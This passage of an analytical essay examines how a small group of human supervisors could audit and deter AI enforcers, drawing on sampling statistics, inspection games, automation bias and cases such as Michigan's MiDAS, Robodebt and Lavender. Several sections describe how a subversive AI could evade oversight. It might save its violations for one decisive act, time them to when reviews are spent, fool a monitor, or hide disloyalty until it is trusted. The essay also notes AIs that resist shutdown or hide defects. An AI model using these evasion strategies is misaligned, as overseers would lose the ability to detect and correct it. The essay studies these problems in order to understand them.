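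An auditor could therefore clear a force that makes 100,000 decisions a day after reading 45 of them. But a tolerable rate of 5% would allow 5,000 wrong decisions a day. Auditors can also accept 90% confidence because they normally get further evidence from interviews, observation and other tests. To show with 95% confidence that the enforcers' error rate was below 0.1%, supervisors who made no mistakes would need those 2,995 reviews and would have to find no errors.

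Under GAO's other rules, an item generally counts as a mistake if the auditor cannot examine it, perhaps because the papers have disappeared. If a sample contains too many mistakes, the auditor shouldn't add more items and apply the same table in the hope of a better result. Offices that work separately may need separate samples, because a good average can hide one very bad office. If the enforcers ran 20 such offices and the core wanted the 95% assurance for each, it would need 59,900 reviews, or about 60 days' work.

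The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether a state has secretly removed nuclear material, chooses its tolerance differently. It cares more about the amount removed than the percentage of containers affected, so it uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. In 1977, an advisory group proposed numbers for this and the agency's other detection goals and called them provisional, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

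Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain the agency's method in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. The method combines the hypergeometric chance of selecting a defective container with the chance that the measurement reveals the defect, which corresponds to sensitivity (s) here. If a sample includes i defective containers, inspectors miss them all with probability (1 − s)^i, and the method averages this over every possible i. In a realistic but invented example, inspectors measure 44 of a plant's 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. If one cylinder is nearly empty, they have a 44 in 500 chance of catching it, or 8.8%.

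A core would have a similar reason to set its tolerance for errors by the harm they could do. Wrongly freezing 100 bank accounts a day might cause only complaints, but wrongly shooting one popular general could start a mutiny. No sample could prove that the enforcers never made mistakes. NAPPO, a plant-protection organisation for North America, warns inspectors that sampling can't prove a pest is absent, only show, with a stated confidence, that it is rarer than some chosen level. If the supervisors did 1,000 reviews and found nothing wrong, the enforcers could still be making up to about 300 errors a day (at 95% confidence), or about 430 if the supervisors caught only 70% of the errors they reviewed.

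### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, describes "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a low threshold catches harmless people and a high one misses real opponents. Its example is a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. A city of a million would have 100 threats. If the system is right 99% of the time about both threats and harmless people, it flags 99 threats and 9,999 harmless people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged are threats. Fifty supervisors would need about ten days to review them all. If the regime raised the threshold so that the system flagged only 0.1% of harmless people but missed 40 of the threats, the supervisors would have about 1,060 cases, roughly a day's work. The regime could also act on every flag without review, but then nobody would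 stop false alarms from becoming arrests.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true as long as the error rates stay the same, but better AI could lower them. If the system wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless people, about half the people it flagged would be real threats, and the core could review everyone flagged in a morning. Their stronger argument is that the error rates may not fall that far. People who know the system looks for certain words or journeys will change their slang or leave their phones at home. Officials may also hide bad news if the centre judges them on stability, or exaggerate it if they are under orders to be vigilant.

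Research on censorship provides some evidence for this. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) used Chinese data and an AI experiment to show that a censorship system became less accurate where there had been more repression, because frightened people reveal less for it to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a government could train its systems on posts from freer foreign platforms. These posts are only partly useful, because people in China discuss politics differently from people on X or Facebook, and often in coded language.

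### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic Health Code system, which gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. They describe people who received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or any practical way to appeal. These people were false positives in the ordinary sense, and the case shows how a fixed cut-off applied to a whole population can turn a technical error into a grievance.

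The events in Henan province are weaker evidence. In 2022, customers of several rural banks there found that their codes had turned red when they tried to withdraw their savings. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the official investigation found that two officials had decided to turn the codes red and three other people had carried this out. It affected 1,317 customers, 871 of whom were outside the province. The officials deliberately used the system against people who might protest, so a better threshold would not have prevented this, and we can't learn from the case where the threshold should have been. The local officials also embarrassed the leaders in Beijing by abusing a national system, apparently without their approval. Those leaders would probably have cared more about that than about a few hundred honest mistakes.

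In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", their term for swings between strict and loose control. But the protesters were angry about lockdowns that affected whole cities, whether or not the health codes were accurate. Economic and administrative strain also pushed the government to change course, and it detained some protesters while relaxing the health rules. The example is therefore better evidence that harsh control can provoke a backlash than that a prediction threshold caused one.

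No one in these accounts measured how many red codes were wrong, or showed that loosening the controls let more political opponents escape detection. The calibration dilemma remains a good explanation of a choice every such system has to make, but how much that choice harms a regime in practice is still largely unknown.

### Fraud findings in Michigan and debts in Australia

Better figures come from two democracies that automated the pursuit of people who had claimed benefits. Both systems produced a huge number of accusations with little human checking, though neither used the kind of AI that a core would supervise.

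Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. The system decided by itself that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85% (about 34,000) of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It had also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in which the computer had started the case and an investigator had then taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't show how much the investigators helped, but they do show that involving a person didn't guarantee a correct finding.

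An earlier release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes many of these mistakes to averaging someone's wages over a whole quarter, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals up to that point. A worker who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those when she claimed benefits. The release covered only cases with some staff involvement, but it shows how one bad assumption can produce thousands of wrong decisions.

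The definition of an error also matters. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. A reviewer who checked only for an overpayment would have approved many of the findings that the agency later withdrew.

The first warnings came from outside the agency. Judges who heard appeals noted the problem with the data in many of their decisions. The backlog of appeals had begun to grow before MiDAS started and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In February 2016 the state auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*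 (2017). In December a partial review by the state found an error rate of 93%, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a member of Congress was demanding a review of every case. The full review ended in August 2017, nearly four years after the automatic decisions began.

The rates of 92% and 93% were both too high for the computer's findings as a whole, because people who appeal are not a random sample and the partial review covered only some of the cases. A random sample would have corrected this with little work. With 85% of the findings wrong, two files picked at random would have had a 98% chance of including at least one mistake, and the 20 files a supervisor might read in a day would have included about 17 on average. But sampling works only if the reviewer can recognize the mistakes. A reviewer who accepted the agency's practice of averaging wages would almost never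 have caught the most common error.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged income. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have been working while he claimed benefits. He would then have had to explain the difference or repay the money. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the official inquiry's finding that the department did nothing to investigate such discrepancies before demanding explanations. JURIST puts the number of wrongful debts at 470,000. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for the inquiry, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

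These figures don't give an error rate, because the government reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, whether or not the person had been overpaid. It did this because the method was unlawful. Nobody checked each case, so some of the people may have owed something. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued with it until November 2019. The government cancelled the debts in 2020, after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

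Both governments had courts, journalists and opposition politicians who could keep raising the problem, and still took years to correct their errors. A core might lack all three. It could partly compensate with random reviews, which would have revealed an error rate like Michigan's within a day. But if the leader ignored the results, as Australian ministers ignored the tribunals, the core would know how often its enforcers were wrong but be unable to correct them.

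### Showing that errors are rare enough

Anyone measuring the enforcers' error rate would first have to decide which decisions to count. Suppose that 98,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions leave somebody alone and 2,000 punish somebody, and that all 100 errors are among the punishments. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, but 5% of the punishments are wrong. Michigan's 85% is likewise the share of accusations that were wrong. The two kinds of decision need separate samples, and the ones that leave people alone are probably harder to check, because someone who escapes punishment by mistake will not complain.

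The core would then need a limit and a test that a reasonably good force could pass. Checking 2,995 decisions and allowing no errors is a poor test, because a force with an error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would fail it 78% of the time. A month of reviews allows a much better one. If perfect supervisors check 30,000 decisions and accept the force only when they find 20 errors or fewer, a force with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about 4% of the time and one with a rate of 0.05% about 92% of the time. The result depends heavily on the share of errors the supervisors recognise. If they recognised only 70% but believed they recognised them all, the force with the 0.1% rate would pass nearly half the time.

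They would therefore need an independent estimate of how many errors they missed. They could get one by having other people check some of the same cases against better evidence, such as witnesses or original bank records, instead of the enforcer's file. Michigan's investigators worked on cases that the computer had started, and many of their findings were still wrong.

Even this would not be enough for some decisions. Suppose the enforcers detain a woman because they predict that she will organise a strike. A reviewer could check that they had the right woman and an accurate record of what she had said. But no number of reviews could show whether the prediction was right, because she can't organise a strike from prison.

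A ruler might accept a fairly high error rate for minor penalties. A hundred wrong penalties a day would be 36,500 a year, or fewer than one for every thousand people in a country of fifty million. The same number of errors in a single city, or among the families of army officers, could be far more dangerous to him, so he could learn little about his own safety from a national average.

Decisions to kill would need a much lower limit, and the supervisors should review all of them before the enforcers act, rather than a sample. If 100 of the day's decisions concerned lethal force, this would leave 900 reviews for everything else. With 70% sensitivity, the supervisors would still let through three in ten of the wrongful killings.

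## How much checking stops deliberate subversion

A random sample shows how common honest mistakes are, but an AI working against its supervisors can behave well until a single bad act would matter most. The supervisors need to know how likely they are to catch such an act, and whether that chance is high enough to deter the AI.

Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to inspect for violations of disarmament treaties. In their models, known as inspection games, an inspector can check only some of what another party does, and that party may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from factory quality control, where nobody is trying to hide the faults.

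### The deterrence threshold

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) introduces its subject with a simple case, ticket inspection in Munich. A passenger can pay the fare or risk a fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine €60 (invented figures), a passenger who thinks only about money will pay as long as inspectors check more than one passenger in 20. Munich's real figures came close to this rule, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time.

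He then turns to a state that has signed an arms treaty. Let d be what the state gains from a violation that nobody detects, b what it loses if the inspectors catch it, and P the chance that they do. Obeying the treaty brings neither gain nor loss. Violating it brings, on average:

(1 − P)d − Pb

The state does better by obeying if this is negative, which means that:

P > d/(b + d)

If the gain is nine times the penalty, the detection probability must exceed 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. At exactly 90%, ten attempts would on average bring one gain of nine and nine penalties of one, so the state would break even.

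| Gain compared with the penalty | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1/99 of the penalty | more than 1% |
| 1/9 of the penalty | more than 10% |
| Equal to the penalty | more than 50% |
| 9 times the penalty | more than 90% |
| 99 times the penalty | more than 99% |

In the running example, the fifty supervisors review 1% of decisions. If they choose at random and recognise every bad decision they read, they can deter only violations for which the penalty is more than 99 times the gain. If they recognise only 70% of the bad decisions they read, the detection probability falls to 0.7% and the penalty must be more than about 142 times the gain. Even with enough supervisors to review every decision once, they would catch only 70% of the bad ones, which deters an AI only if its gain is less than about 2.3 times the penalty.

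An AI that wants to free one prisoner might gain little, but one that wants to run the country could gain thousands of times more than the core could take away from it, which would put the threshold above 99.9%.

### One decisive act and many small ones

Suppose the AI commits k bad acts, and the supervisors review a random 1% of all decisions and recognize every bad act they review. Their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 1% for a single act, about 10% for ten and 95% for 300.

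| Bad acts | Perfect reviewers | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |

Random audits are good at exposing repeated subversion. If the enforcers quietly spared ten of the leader's opponents a day, reviewers who recognized every wrong decision they checked would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case within a month. They might take it for an honest mistake, but they would have a reason to look for similar cases.

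A single decisive act would almost certainly escape them. For a 90% chance of catching it, the core would have to check 90,000 decisions a day, which would take 4,500 perfect supervisors. The threshold also applies only if the inspector can still impose the penalty after finding the violation. He could not do so after a successful coup, so only a check before such an act can help.

Some evidence on prevention comes from a simulated town in which ten AI agents could work, vote, steal, and threaten or punch one another. For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran the simulation 79 times with agents based on one of xAI's Grok models. In eight runs, software blocked all 124 attempted crimes before they took effect. In another run, the software allowed a limited number of threats, and the agents turned to punching once they had used these up.

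Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped to design the system they tested, but their result would be hard to dispute anyway, because an act that the software blocks cannot happen. The software could easily recognise a punch because the agent had to use a command for punching. It is much harder for a supervisor who has to approve an arrest to judge whether the enforcer has a hidden reason for it. The move from threats to punches also matters because the core would have to decide beforehand which acts could be decisive, and the AI would have a strong reason to look for one that was not on the list.

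### Directing the reviews

The supervisors can catch far more bad acts if a monitor picks the 1,000 most suspicious decisions for them to read. If 80% of bad acts are in that 1%, and the supervisors recognise 70% of the bad acts they read, they catch 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all bad acts. That is 80 times the 0.7% they would catch by reading a random 1% of decisions.

If each bad act had an independent 56% chance of discovery, the core would have an 81% chance of catching at least one of two acts and a 91% chance of catching at least one of three. A campaign of several acts would therefore be very unlikely to stay hidden. Experiments in AI control, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, have similarly found that protocols such as having a weaker, trusted model monitor a stronger one make hidden sabotage much less likely to get through, though it is still possible.

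A single act would still succeed 44% of the time. By the deterrence formula, a 56% detection probability deters the AI only if its gain is less than about 1.3 times the penalty. Raising detection to 90% would require the monitor and the reviewers each to be right about 95% of the time. These calculations also assume that the monitor's ranking stays as accurate when an AI is trying to fool it, which is a separate problem.

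A core could also use more of its reviews on the most important kinds of decision. Avenhaus reports that in the best inspection plans, inspectors work hardest where violators have the most to gain, and that violations are concentrated there too. Suppose that 500 of the day's decisions move armed units or change who guards the leader, and that the AI would gain nine times what it stands to lose from a bad one. Reviewing each decision once gives a 70% chance of detection, well below the necessary 90%. A second review raises it to 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) if the two reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewing all 500 twice would use all 1,000 of the day's reviews, leaving the other 99,500 decisions unread.

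### False alarms, announcements and timing

Inspectors sometimes accuse an innocent party. If this happens with probability a and the party loses f when accused, obeying brings an average loss of af instead of zero, and the threshold rises to (d + af)/(b + d). With a gain of nine, a penalty of one and a 10% chance of a false alarm that brings a loss of half the penalty, the inspector needs a detection probability of 90.5% instead of 90%. The effect is small here but grows as false alarms become more frequent. An AI that expected its supervisors to retrain it regardless of how it behaved would have no reason to behave well.

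False alarms also burden the inspector, and in Avenhaus's model the larger problem is that they tempt him to stop inspecting. If the other party always obeyed, inspections would produce only false alarms. If the inspector then stopped, the other party would again benefit from violations. The inspector can prevent this by announcing beforehand how strictly he will check and committing to it, even when he has found no violations for a long time. The other party's best reply is then to obey. The inspector should announce how often he will check, but not which cases.

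The number of checks left must also stay secret. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than days and a party that can count them. Suppose he has one inspection for three days and the penalty equals the gain from one violation. His best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/2. If he commits to this plan, the other party obeys until he has used his inspection, then violates on every remaining day. If it wants only one violation, it gets away with it half the time. Enforcers that could tell when the core had finished its 1,000 reviews would similarly know that they wouldn't be checked for the rest of the day.

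In von Stengel's model, some violations can be worth more than others. For example, a state might steal nuclear material several times, with the last theft completing a bomb. The inspector can use the same plan throughout only because the model assumes the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, which may not be true for an AI. If the core would shut down an AI for freeing one prisoner, the core can hardly punish the AI more for attempting a coup, so the threat of punishment is weakest against the most serious violations.

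Timing matters when the gain from a violation grows the longer it lasts. Avenhaus considers a facility that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, with one extra visit in between. Without the extra visit, a violation that began in January would last a year, so the penalty would have to exceed a full year's gain to deter it. If the inspectors visit openly at the end of June and never miss a violation, a violation can last only half a year, either before or after the visit, so the penalty has to exceed only half a year's gain. If they come on a random date and the violator cannot tell whether they have been, the penalty has to exceed only about 37% of a year's gain. This is a reason for the core to hide its checks from the enforcers.

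How soon a violation must be detected depends on how quickly the violator can do something irreversible. In nuclear safeguards, the critical time is roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, it ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. The core might have weeks to detect an AI enforcer that was slowly stockpiling weapons, but only a few seconds if the enforcer was already armed.

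### Whether an AI has anything to lose

All of this assumes that the AI weighs a gain against a penalty. *Superintelligence and Law* lists penalties a legal system might use against AI agents that break the law: disabling them, barring them from some activities, confiscating their assets, modifying them or destroying them. A core could do most of these things to its enforcers, but they might not mind.

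*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says that most systems in use today have no lasting concern for themselves. Developers could try to build in such a concern so that the core could threaten its enforcers, but both works warn that this could backfire. An AI that cared about its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects, which would make it a more dangerous enforcer.

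Against this, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an AI needs only goals, not feelings, to respond to incentives. An enforcer that wanted to protect a political party could not do so after the core had shut it down, so it might avoid shutdown even without fearing it. This seems right for an AI with lasting goals, which is also the kind most likely to subvert its supervisors. But such an AI may still have little to lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI whose developers would modify it or shut it down as soon as it openly pursued its own goals. If it obeys, it achieves nothing it wants, so even a rebellion that will probably fail is worth trying. In the formula, b is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%.

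Forethought therefore proposes to give such an AI something to lose by paying it for its work. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally, and expected a rebellion to succeed half the time, would want more than half the universe in exchange for not rebelling. But developers might train an AI to prefer a small, likely reward to a large, unlikely one. In Forethought's example, an AI with a strong preference for likely rewards would turn down a 50% chance of ruling the universe for a 51% chance of $394, or about 10 cents a day. The scheme fails if the AI is almost certain it would win, or if it doesn't believe it will be paid. A ruler with a record of betraying his allies might struggle to convince the AI that he will pay.

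Experiments suggest that models differ in whether audits and fines affect their compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models each chose a supplier for an imaginary company. The law required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told only that the law required it. It complied 34% of the time when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and always complied when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always complied with or without the $2,400 fine.

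Gemini's answers fit the deterrence formula surprisingly well, but the company would have paid the fine, so they show only that the model could weigh penalties for its employer, not that it feared any for itself. They also suggest that announcing a weak inspection policy could be dangerous, because an AI that would have obeyed a plain order might start weighing the risk of punishment once it learned that supervisors read only 1% of its decisions. The models that ignored the fine are closer to the ideal in *Superintelligence and Law*, AI that obeys the law without any threat. A leader might not want such AI, since it could also refuse his illegal orders.

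In the simulated town, punishment did not stop the worst offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave one agent, Anchor, a profile that asked it to "manufacture productive conflict". In the ten runs that best tested punishment, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and a penalized agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. But punishment was too unlikely to deter a calculating agent. A crime earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so crime was unprofitable only if the chance of punishment was above 38% (80/210). Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of the crimes. The experiment shows that an AI whose instructions ask for conflict can ignore punishment, but not how it would have behaved if punishment had been likely enough to make crime unprofitable.

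*Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that correcting bad behaviour during training can change how visible it is without getting rid of it. If the core's only penalty for a bad act it discovered were retraining, an enforcer might learn to commit only the kind of bad act that supervisors overlook.

### What catching one copy would change

If the enforcers are copies of one system, a copy that gets caught puts all the others at risk. Ten copies that each tried one bad act would together run the same risk of being caught as one copy that tried ten. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, argues in *Catching AIs red-handed* that an AI is less likely to escape once its developers have caught it even a few times, because they then know it is working against them and can look for similar attempts. The first attempt therefore matters a great deal to both the AI and its developers.

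This should increase the penalty if each copy cares what happens to the rest, which Forethought leaves open. A copy that cared only about its own rewards could ignore the danger to the others, while copies that all wanted to protect the same political party would lose thousands of allies at once. News of a punishment can also change how other systems behave. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had received a fine raised its compliance from 8% to 92% when audits were unlikely.

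The core would have to be willing to act on what it found. Redwood Research expects many people at an AI company to oppose shutting down a valuable model, even after it has tried to escape, and suggests that companies commit themselves in advance. A ruler would find this much harder, because shutting down every copy might immediately leave him without police, and his enforcers would presumably know that.

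Shared exposure also gives a disloyal AI a reason to avoid small violations and wait for one large one. In a scenario from Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a disloyal model never tries to take over because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. By deterring it, the checks also hide its disloyalty from its developers, who deploy a more capable successor that eventually takes over. A leader whose supervisors found nothing for a year might likewise give the enforcers more power.

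### What would settle whether deterrence works

Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors can often work out the best times to inspect from technical facts such as detection rates. To know whether inspections will deter anyone, they also need to know what the other party stands to gain and lose. Researchers have begun to measure something like these stakes in AI. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) asked an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to compare many pairs of goals and pairs of harms, and used its answers to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. Together, the two scales explained more than half of the variation in whether the model would cause a given harm to protect a given goal.

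They also found that when the model had to discover the conflict for itself in a simulated mailbox, it rarely did harm, mostly because it never got as far as deciding whether to, rather than because it refused. Similarly, an enforcer may commit no violations in a test of deterrence because it missed the opportunity, not because it was deterred.

A convincing test would vary the chance of detection and the size of the penalty separately, make the penalty fall on the AI's own goals, and see whether violations stopped near the predicted threshold. The AI would also have to believe the opportunity was real. Even then, the test would involve only small stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* partly addresses this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously in low-stakes gambles and testing whether it stays cautious when the stakes are astronomically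 high. But those gambles are imaginary, so the model gives up nothing by declining them, unlike an enforcer that declines a real chance to take over a country.

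## How much a few people can really review

If the fifty supervisors had to approve all 100,000 of the day's decisions, each would have 2,000 to review. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 14 seconds per decision, while a thorough review in the running example takes 24 minutes.

Fourteen seconds is sometimes enough to spot a mistake, such as an arrest order for a man with a photograph of a woman. Supervisors who thoroughly review 1,000 random decisions and recognise 70% of the bad ones catch, on average, fewer than one of the day's 100 errors. If they glanced at every decision and recognised only 2% of the errors, they would catch two. But if they also stopped 1% of the good decisions by mistake, they would have about 1,000 doubtful cases to look into. That would take all fifty of them another full day, so they would soon learn to let doubtful cases through.

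### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known reports of such short reviews come from the war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

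Utrecht University quotes an officer from the investigation who spent 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day". Sixty approvals at that speed take only 20 minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain the haste. Abraham's sources describe constant pressure for more targets, and one thought that junior militants weren't worth an officer's time. Fifty people could have reviewed all 37,000 suspects in 37 working days, spending 24 minutes on each.

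According to Abraham's sources, the army approved this use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred suspects and found that the system was right about 90% of them. If that rate held for all 37,000 suspects, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check could identify only those in the sample. The sources mention mistakes involving civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes.

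The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF did not say in either statement how long a review takes.

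Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing how people used it in the first weeks. He calculates from the army's figures that it struck about 36 targets an hour during the first 100 hours. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets carefully. If each target went to one lawyer, they would have had nearly 17 minutes for each, which might have allowed careful review. However, the number of lawyers is a guess, and a former military lawyer replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review. The defence think tank RUSI notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

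The dispute shows that a leader would learn little from being told that a person had approved every strike, because that would be true whether his supervisors spent 20 seconds or half an hour reviewing each one.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, a supervisor who reviews twenty a day will see a wrong one about once every fifty working days. People who search for rare things get used to answering "nothing wrong" because that answer is nearly always right.

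People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People in the study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

People can miss far more targets when those targets appear less than 1% of the time. In a luggage-search game, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the core caught only 27% of the errors it reviewed, it would need about 11 days of reviews for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with just over four days if it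 caught 70%. The comparison is rough, because the players had 78 kinds of item to look for and lost nothing important when they missed one.

The effect also appears in people doing their real jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

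The clinic and the session also differed in other ways. There were only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate in the clinic could have been from about 18% to 45%. But the radiologists didn't know which cases were planted, which makes this better evidence about a core than most laboratory experiments. Their result also matches the 70% sensitivity in the running example, though they were experts who had trained for years to spot what they were looking for.

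Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items stays about the same. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to show the largest effects, so the published average may be too high.

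A core could therefore catch more errors by telling its supervisors to be more suspicious, but they would also stop more good decisions. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. If the supervisors changed in the same way, they would raise about 70 more false alarms a day and find one more real error every five or six days.

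Attention also drifts. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in such experiments soon disappear, whereas a screener's image stays until the screener moves on. A lapse might therefore matter less to a supervisor reading a file than to a guard watching live cameras. But a supervisor can also turn every page while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. We don't yet know how much worse a supervisor would be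 at the twentieth file than at the first.

### When the machine has already given an answer

Supervisors would also begin most reviews by seeing the enforcer's decision, which would nearly always be right. People tend to rely too much on automated systems and discount evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system hasn't flagged.

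The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Far fewer radiologists gave the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
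|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment is an imperfect comparison, because it used a sham AI and rating a mammogram differs from judging an arrest. But the radiologists came to trust the AI after only ten correct answers. The supervisors of an enforcer that was right 999 times in 1,000 would usually see a much longer run of correct decisions before a mistake, so they would have more time to come to trust it.

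Experience seems to help reviewers resist AI errors, though studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine doctors each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. A leader who chose supervisors mainly for loyalty might have few such experts.

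*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, another 2025 study, found that AI advice still made both students and qualified radiographers more accurate overall, even though the AI performed poorly. But where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among radiographers. That drop is a problem for the core because its supervisors are there precisely for the cases where the AI is wrong.

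People can also become more confident without reviewing the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes changed how sure they were of a rating but not the rating itself, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A supervisor's stated confidence in a decision may therefore partly reflect his trust in the enforcer.

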